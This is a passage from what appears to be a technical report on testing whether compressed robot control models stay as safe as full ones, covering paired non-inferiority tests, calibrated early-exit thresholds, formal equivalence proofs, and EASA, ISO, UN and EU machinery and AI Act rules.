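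Using the same seed only gives both models the same start. Once their movements differ, they receive different images. Many policies also sample their movements at random, so the full model may be safe in one run and unsafe in the next on the same scene. Running it twice on some scenes, with different random draws, shows how often its result changes between safe and unsafe. Matched refusal tests can use the same design, counting refusals instead of violations.

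### How many runs the comparison takes

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the deployed model g is worse than the full model f by at least a margin Δ, and g passes only if the data rule that out. Finding "no significant difference" between f and g proves little, because a small test would miss most differences.

Suppose f is unsafe in 20% of runs and the developer will accept a rise of up to 2 points. If each model gets its own scenes, the number of runs needed per model is

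n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p_f(1 − p_f) + p_g(1 − p_g)] / Δ²

Here p_f and p_g are the two unsafe rates. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a model that is exactly 2 points worse a 5% chance of passing. Setting z_β to 0.842 gives a model that is no worse an 80% chance. With both rates at 0.2,

n = 6.18 · 0.32 / 0.0004 ≈ 4,900

Fan and colleagues used 200 runs for each LIBERO set. With that many runs per model, the same calculation could rule out only a rise of about 10 points or more.

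Pairing the scenes replaces the term in square brackets with ψ, the share of scenes in which exactly one of the two models is unsafe (assuming their true rates are equal):

n = (z_α + z_β)² · ψ / Δ²

If the two models' results were unrelated, ψ would be 0.32 and pairing would not reduce the number of scenes needed. If the models disagreed on 10% of scenes (ψ = 0.10), about 1,550 scenes would be enough. Pairing helps more when the outcome depends mostly on the scene rather than on chance. For example, if both models are unsafe 5% of the time in half of the scenes and 35% of the time in the other half, and chance affects each run independently, ψ is 0.275 and the test still needs about 4,250 scenes. A pilot with a few hundred scenes would give a rough estimate of ψ.

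Say the developer runs 1,600 scenes. Both models are unsafe in 240 of them, only g in 85, and only f in 75. The measured rise is 10 scenes, or 0.6 points. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is

0.6 + 1.645 · 100 · √(85 + 75) / 1,600 ≈ 1.9 points

so g passes. If the split were 90 to 70, the measured rise would be 1.25 points and the upper end 2.55, and g would fail even though its measured rise was below 2 points.

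The simulator has to run in real time, so 1,550 runs of 30 seconds each take about 13 hours on one robot computer. Testing both models on a physical robot that someone has to reset would take about four working weeks at three minutes per run. A developer who tries several compressed versions needs fresh scenes for the final test. If ten versions are each exactly 2 points worse and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

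Severe harms need a different calculation, because f may never have caused them in testing. If g strikes a person in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no strike in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without a strike give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly five strikes a day for a robot that does 500 tasks a day. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a strike, and even those provide no evidence about strikes if no test scene contained a person.

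### Calibrating the exit threshold

If the deployed model saves time by exiting early, the developer can also set the exit threshold to limit how far it departs from the full model. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) adapts a statistical method called risk control for this purpose. Its networks stop at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold λ. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the answer at that exit differs from the last layer's and 0 if it matches, so the data doesn't need labels.

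The developer collects n calibration inputs, runs all the layers on each one, and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ ε

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration inputs, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the chosen limit. The expected loss on new inputs then stays at or below ε, provided that two assumptions hold. The new inputs must come from the same source as the calibration inputs, and later exits must be at least as good as earlier ones on average.

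This could replace the hand-tuned threshold in a navigation policy like EdgeNav-QE, which picks one of four actions at each step. Take 500 calibration frames and a limit of 5%. If k is the number of frames where the early exit picks a different action, the condition becomes (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most 24 such frames. With these invented counts, the developer would choose 0.8:

| Confidence threshold | Frames with a different action | (k + 1)/501 |
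|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41 | 8.4% |
| 0.7 | 29 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 22 | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.0% |

The limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold whose true loss exceeds 5%. A stricter version replaces the measured loss with an upper confidence bound, and the limit then holds with, say, 90% probability for the set actually drawn. Jazbec and colleagues tested both versions on the ImageNet photo collection with 100 calibration images and a 5% limit on lost accuracy. Their networks ran about 61% fewer layers with the average guarantee and 46% fewer with the strict one.

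Tight limits on lost quality remove most of the benefit of exiting early. When a network labeled every pixel of street scenes under the strict version, a 5% limit let it exit 34 to 36% earlier on average, while a 1% limit let it exit only 5 to 10% earlier.

The assumption about later exits can also fail. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that in many of its models, risk did not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increased. It used Learn-then-Test, which does not need the assumption. Jazbec and colleagues prefer their own method because it saves more computation when the assumption holds. The assumption may not hold for refusals, since Li and Harris found that restoring a skipped layer sometimes made a language model's answers less safe.

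Other work extends the method to designs closer to a robot's. *SAFE-KD* (2026) calibrates each exit of a distilled vision network separately, which would suit policies such as DeeR-VLA that have a different threshold at each exit. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) gives a reasoning model two thresholds, one for stopping when its confidence is high and one for abandoning the problem when its confidence is too low to justify continuing. A robot could use the lower threshold to stop and ask a person.

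### Why a moving robot strains the guarantee

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) cites as an advantage that risk control requires no particular data distribution, but the data met in use must still resemble the calibration data. A robot's movements change what its camera sees next, so the early-exit policy can drift into positions that are absent from calibration frames collected with the full policy.

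*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a warning threshold in a VLA controller that replans sooner when a warning score is high. The threshold came from runs with a fixed planning schedule, and 10% of scores should have exceeded it. Instead, 15.6% did on the fixed schedule and 33.3% did when the controller set its own schedule. The controller replans most often in situations that produce high scores, so these situations come up more often than in the calibration data. The paper therefore claims the 10% guarantee only for a monitor that does not influence the schedule.

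Frames from the same run also resemble each other. Five hundred frames from ten runs contain less information than 500 separate scenes, so using the number of frames as n in the formula overstates the evidence. The limit also applies to each decision, not to a whole run. If the full and deployed models choose different actions in 5% of decisions, they differ 2.5 times on average in a run of 50 decisions, and a single different action can cause a collision.

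A developer could avoid the last two problems, and much of the drift, by treating each whole run as one data point. For each candidate threshold, the early-exit policy would run on the same n scenes as the full policy, with the loss

ℓ = v_λ − v_f

where v is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. The formula permits negative losses, so the expected loss is the rise in the unsafe rate. With 1,000 scenes and a limit of 2 points, a threshold passes if the early-exit policy is unsafe in at most 19 more scenes than the full policy. This takes 1,000 runs for every threshold and gives less assurance than the non-inferiority test. If the two policies disagreed on a tenth of the scenes, a threshold that was truly 3 points worse would still pass about one time in seven.

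*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for situations that a new policy makes more common. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies risk control to VLAs.

None of this protects against rare hazards, because they barely affect an average over all inputs. The method also judges the early exit by comparing it with the full model. If the loss measures only agreement, an early exit that causes the same collision as the full model has a loss of zero.

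### Proving that two networks stay close

Formal verification covers every input in a region instead of a sample. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare two definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X

They are Top-1 equivalent if their highest-scoring output is the same for every x in X.

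The ε version suits movements, where a safety margin can absorb a small deviation. But it bounds each output separately, so a deviation of 0.5 mm per movement could add up to 2.5 cm over 50 movements, even before the robot's changed position affects the images it receives. Top-1 equivalence suits a choice such as whether to decline an instruction. A small ε doesn't guarantee top-1 equivalence. If f scores "continue" at 0.51 and "decline" at 0.49, lowering the first score by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 would reverse the decision.

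Verifying either property is coNP-complete for networks built from weighted sums and ReLU steps, which set negative values to zero. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

*ReluDiff* (2020) made it easier to bound the difference between a network and its compressed version by tracking that difference layer by layer. Suppose the original network f computes 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂, the compressed network g computes 1.0x₁ + 0.5x₂, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Analyzing the networks separately puts f between 0 and 1.3 and g between 0 and 1.5, which bounds f − g only between −1.5 and 1.3. Subtracting the weights first gives −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the bounds for the ReLU steps.

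Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, compared pruned networks with their originals. For the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved ε-equivalence, meaning that the outputs differ by at most ε, in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. For networks that read handwritten digits, it proved equivalence in 352 cases and found a counterexample in 62. Tracking the difference between the networks did not help with Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to pick the same class, for reasons that Teuber and colleagues consider fundamental. This limits the approach's use for semantic safety, where the decision matters more than the size of the change.

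They also note that pruned networks rarely agree with their originals over a large region, so they propose requiring agreement only where f's confidence is above a chosen threshold. This relaxation depends on f being well calibrated. If f were as overconfident as the 4-bit Qwen in Erol's tests, the threshold would exclude almost no inputs.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in a different way. It certifies that f and g differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region, for both quantized and pruned networks. It measures that share by treating the inputs as independent and, for example, uniformly distributed in a box around a reference input. For a robot's camera, almost all of that box consists of images with random noise in every pixel, so a certificate for 99% of the box could exclude every image in which a hand enters the scene.

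These networks are tiny compared with a VLA. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input and has about 13,000 weights. OpenVLA takes 150,528 pixel values per frame and has over half a million times as many weights. *SimCert* still used ACAS Xu and the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Faster computers alone would not make formal comparison work for VLAs. VeryDiff and SimCert analyse feed-forward ReLU networks, while VLAs rely on attention. Their advantage also comes from similar weights in matching layers, which a distilled model doesn't share with the original. A proof about the weights does not cover the software that runs them. For now, a developer could use formal comparison only on a small separate network, such as a compressed collision detector that takes a few distances as input.

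### Which method for which harm

| Method | What it certifies | Cost | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | The unsafe rate rises by less than a set margin in scenes like those tested | About 1,550 to 4,900 runs per model in the example above | Physical harm, and semantic harm with matched scenes |
| Risk control | Average loss against the full model stays below a limit | Hundreds of calibration frames, or a full set of runs for each threshold | Common errors from stopping too early |
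| Formal comparison | Outputs stay within ε for every input in a region, or for a set share of them | Hard computation, out of reach for a VLA | Small deviations in the movements of a small network |

The paired test works for any kind of compression, including distillation, because it treats both models as black boxes. Risk control needs a setting that the developer can adjust, such as an exit threshold or perhaps the share of visual tokens to keep, and a model already fixed at 4 bits has no such setting.

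Deliberate attacks are the hardest case for semantic safety. An attacker searches for wording that the deployed model will obey, so the resulting instructions fall outside the distribution that the developer sampled. Compression can turn individual refusals into compliance even when the overall refusal rate stays the same, so a paired test could pass while such wordings exist. Only a proof over all inputs would rule them out, and nobody can yet produce one for a VLA, so a developer also has to attack the deployed model directly.

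## What aviation, road and machinery rules require of a compressed model

A developer who has tested the deployed model may also have to show the results to a regulator or an independent test body. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's systems before they enter service. US carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator can intervene afterwards. European robot makers also certify most of their own machines, but an independent body must assess some safety functions that use machine learning.

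### EASA's trained model and inference model

The most detailed text on compression comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), EASA separates the trained model, which comes out of training, from the inference model, which runs on the target computer. An applicant for approval has to connect the two:

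1. Before converting the model, set a tolerance for how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, along with limits on memory, latency and worst-case running time.
2. Document any pruning, quantization or similar change and assess its effect on behaviour.
3. Verify that conversion has preserved a list of properties fixed in advance.
4. Run the inference model on the same test data as the trained model and explain any difference. Test it again with sensor noise, bad weather and inputs from outside its intended conditions.
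5. Test it against its requirements on the target computer, then with the real sensors or representative connections to them.

If a change affects the model's behaviour, the applicant must verify the trained model again. In effect, a pruned network is a new trained model, so test results for the unpruned network are no longer enough.

Quantization can count either as implementation or as a change that requires new verification. EASA names it as a change that may affect behaviour, but also allows a new number format during implementation if behaviour stays within the tolerance. Suppose a network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, with a tolerance of 0.5 pixels. A format that moves the predicted corners by at most 0.2 pixels counts as implementation, but a 4-bit version that moves them by 3 pixels must be verified again.

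The applicant proposes the tolerance, so a poor choice can hide a loss. Kaya found that rounding could change a chat model's refusals while barely changing the probability the model assigned to ordinary text. A tolerance on average accuracy would allow such a change.

The guidance also covers cases where the computer or the inference software changes but the model stays the same. The applicant can reuse the evidence about training but has to meet all the implementation objectives again. This seems justified, since a software fault described by Nguyen and colleagues cut a robot's success rate from nine in ten to two in ten with the same weights. Distillation produces a new trained model, so its developer would presumably have to provide the full set of learning evidence as well.

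Compression can make one objective easier. EASA asks for a bound on the gap G between a model's error on its training data and its error in use. One classical bound is

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 100 million examples and d at 1 million, the gap is at most about 23 percentage points. Halving d lowers this to 17. But the bound limits only the gap, so a small model can have a tight bound and still make many errors. EASA concedes that for large neural networks such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

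### Which levels the guidance covers

At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team. A drone flown by a VLA without human supervision would belong to Level 3, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

The evidence an applicant must provide also depends on how serious a failure would be. Aviation grades this by design assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. Some objectives become optional at lower criticality. EASA will initially not accept any machine-learning component with parts at DAL A or B. For now, it will therefore not approve a compressed model whose failure could bring down an aircraft, whatever the model's test results.

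EASA intends to cover large language models, which most VLAs contain, in later guidance. It also notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs a VLA on a Jetson board.

### The state of the aviation rules in late 2026

None of this guidance is binding law. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference, lists two newer documents, both still proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA opened the proposal to comments from crewed and uncrewed aviation for three months.

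The second is a new issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026. EASA extended it to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the next step is to write requirements for each part of aviation.

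Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner, EUROCAE. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint committee dated August 2025, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples, up to DAL C. A VLA trained only on demonstrations might qualify, but one retrained with reinforcement learning, the method Chen and colleagues used to repair their pruned models, would not. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

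Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under the draft, developers must also show that the trained model keeps its performance on the aircraft's hardware. They can show this only after integration, not by checking each piece of software or hardware separately. The paper also reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the deployed model itself. This objection is reasonable for compression, since a well-documented pruning process can still produce a model that makes a robot hit the table.

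### Small drones

Both efforts nominally include drones. The committee's slides name uncrewed aircraft, and the terms of reference for EASA's rule-making, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the two main EU drone regulations among those EASA intends to amend.

The maker of an ordinary small drone does not have to produce either kind of evidence today. Under EU law, drones under 25 kg that fly low and within the pilot's sight fall in an "open" category, which needs no design approval from EASA. The manufacturer declares that the drone meets the product rules in Regulation 2019/945, which contain no learning-assurance objectives. The industry standard sets its requirements by assurance level, and such a drone has none. Riskier flights need an authorisation, and at the higher risk levels EASA examines the drone's design. A manufacturer could meet the concept paper's objectives as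 part of that examination.

### Cars

Two international standards apply to driving models, and both are voluntary unless a contract or national rule makes them binding. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot make out a log in fog. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. If they modify the function, they have to revisit the analysis. Compression can make a scenario hazardous that was harmless with the full model, so engineers can reuse the list of scenarios for the deployed model but must reassess whether each one is hazardous.

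ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a safety life cycle for AI in road vehicles. It covers requirements, data, verification, safety analysis and monitoring after release, and it ends in an assurance argument, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. It also covers confidence in development tools, which seems to include the program that quantizes a model. A carmaker who changes the weights has to check which claims depended on the old ones. Neither standard sets a numerical limit on how much worse a compressed model may perform.

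In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard requires them to test a compressed driving model against its full version. Tesla could therefore release FSD v14 Lite without first giving NHTSA such a comparison. The agency can demand data and order a recall afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days.

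Under UN Regulation No. 156, European carmakers must also have an approved process for software updates and check whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval. If it does, they must contact the approval authority before releasing it.

### Robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function roughly as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could raise the risk. Stopping a robot arm when somebody approaches clearly qualifies. Declining a dangerous instruction could also qualify if the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the model to do it.

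For most machines, the manufacturer checks conformity itself. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, for systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that a VLA with frozen weights does not evolve, but a stricter reading would cover any behaviour learned in training. Until the Commission or a court settles this, it is unclear whether a compressed VLA that ensures safety functions needs an outside assessment.

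The ambiguity also affects the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. A safety component of a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the relevant product law requires a third-party assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements were to apply to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators appear to have settled on the later date in 2026. The negotiations also covered moving AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should check the amended text before planning around either date.

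ISO 10218:2025 sets technical requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the manufacturer's work and Part 2 covers that of the integrator, who builds the robot into a workplace. Safety functions such as a protective stop must reach a stated reliability, commonly performance level d in ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a VLA's errors were equally rare, a developer would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years of continuous operation on one robot. Integrators therefore usually assign such functions to simple certified devices, such as laser scanners.

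### One re-quantized warehouse robot

A manufacturer might update a stationary arm that packs parcels in a European warehouse and was sold after 20 January 2027. The update cuts the VLA's weights from 8 bits to 4 to make room in memory for another program. The arm could rely on a certified laser scanner to stop it when a person comes near, or on the VLA to recognise the person and stop it.

On a robot with the scanner, the update probably doesn't change the protective stop. The manufacturer still has to make sure that new robots sold with the updated software comply with the machinery rules, so it has to check whether the risk assessment still holds, for example for dropped parcels. It records the results in a technical file, which the authorities can request.

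If the VLA itself stops the arm and counts as "self-evolving", a notified body has already examined it. Under the type-examination procedure, the manufacturer has to report any change that may affect conformity and obtain an additional approval. A paired test of the 8-bit and 4-bit versions would be natural evidence. The control system also has to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so an investigator could check which version was running.

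If the warehouse's own engineers quantize the model instead, they take on the manufacturer's duties when the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update that raised the unsafe-episode rate from 20% to 25% might not meet the last condition.

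The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" but defines it differently. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, unless the manufacturer planned for that change in the first assessment. A manufacturer who expects to need a 4-bit version could therefore include it in the first assessment.

The aviation and road rules do not apply to a warehouse. The last three rows of the table show what would happen if a company made the same change to a model in an aircraft or a car.

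| Regime | New evidence owed? | By whom | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, scanner stops the arm | Check of the risk assessment | Manufacturer | Technical file, authorities on request |
| Machinery Regulation, VLA stops the arm | Yes, if the VLA counts as "self-evolving" | Manufacturer | Notified body |
| AI Act, once its duties apply | If the system is high-risk and the change is a substantial modification | Provider, here the manufacturer | Notified body |
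| ISO 10218:2025 | New validation of any safety function affected | Manufacturer or integrator | Technical file, customer |
| EASA guidance, in a certified aircraft | Yes | Applicant | EASA |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, in a car | Revised analysis and assurance argument | Carmaker | Internal or contracted assessors |
| US vehicle law, in a car | None in advance | Carmaker | NHTSA, on request or after finding a defect |

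If the arm stood on a driverless vehicle, the integrator would also have to consult ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Can anyone write requirements for a general-purpose model?

Aviation assurance starts from a list of what the system must do. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a learned model's intended behaviour comes from its training data, not written requirements. EASA admits in its conference paper that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in the usual way.

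The FAA's first test case is a small neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers know what the right answer looks like. This makes it much easier to check than a model told to "tidy the kitchen", a task for which no such algorithm exists.

Applicants also have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the model must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this domain as crucial, because it also guides the choice of training data. A VLA that accepts any sentence has no obvious boundary to its domain. EASA asks applicants who buy a ready-made model to find and deactivate its unused functions. Nobody can list everything a 7-billion-parameter model can do, and its abilities share the same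 weights, so there may be no separate part to switch off.

This criticism is strong against general-purpose robots but weaker against most current deployments. A company can restrict a packing robot to a list of reviewed tasks and write requirements for those. If the full model was acceptable, a developer can also make up for some missing requirements by demanding that the deployed model be no more dangerous than the full one.

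### Does a certified filter make model evidence unnecessary?

Other engineers think the rules require too much evidence about the model. They argue that if a conventional safety component stops every dangerous action, regulators should certify only that component, not the neural network. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies this idea to aircraft, using a monitor to keep a complex function within safe bounds. Similarly, EASA accepts that an AI tool used by an aviation company may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

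For contact with people, the argument is convincing where the filter has its own certified sensor, such as a laser scanner, which works the same way whether the VLA runs at 16-bit or 4-bit precision. The argument is less convincing for AEGIS and similar filters, which find obstacles with their own neural networks. Conventional certification cannot cover those networks, so developers still need evidence that a neural network is safe, now for the filter instead of the VLA.

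A filter also has to cover every harm that matters. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its "defined task and movement space". Certified joint limits can enforce the movement space but not the task, because an arm can stay within them while crushing a parcel that contains a lithium battery instead of packing it.

Even if a safety filter is suitable, how often it fails depends on how often the model triggers it. Suppose the filter is a protective stop that fails once in 100,000 demands. If the full model causes one demand a day, the stop fails about once in 274 years. If the 4-bit version makes more errors and causes 50 demands a day, the same stop fails about once in five and a half years. A manufacturer who relies on a certified stop therefore still has to measure how often the deployed model triggers it.
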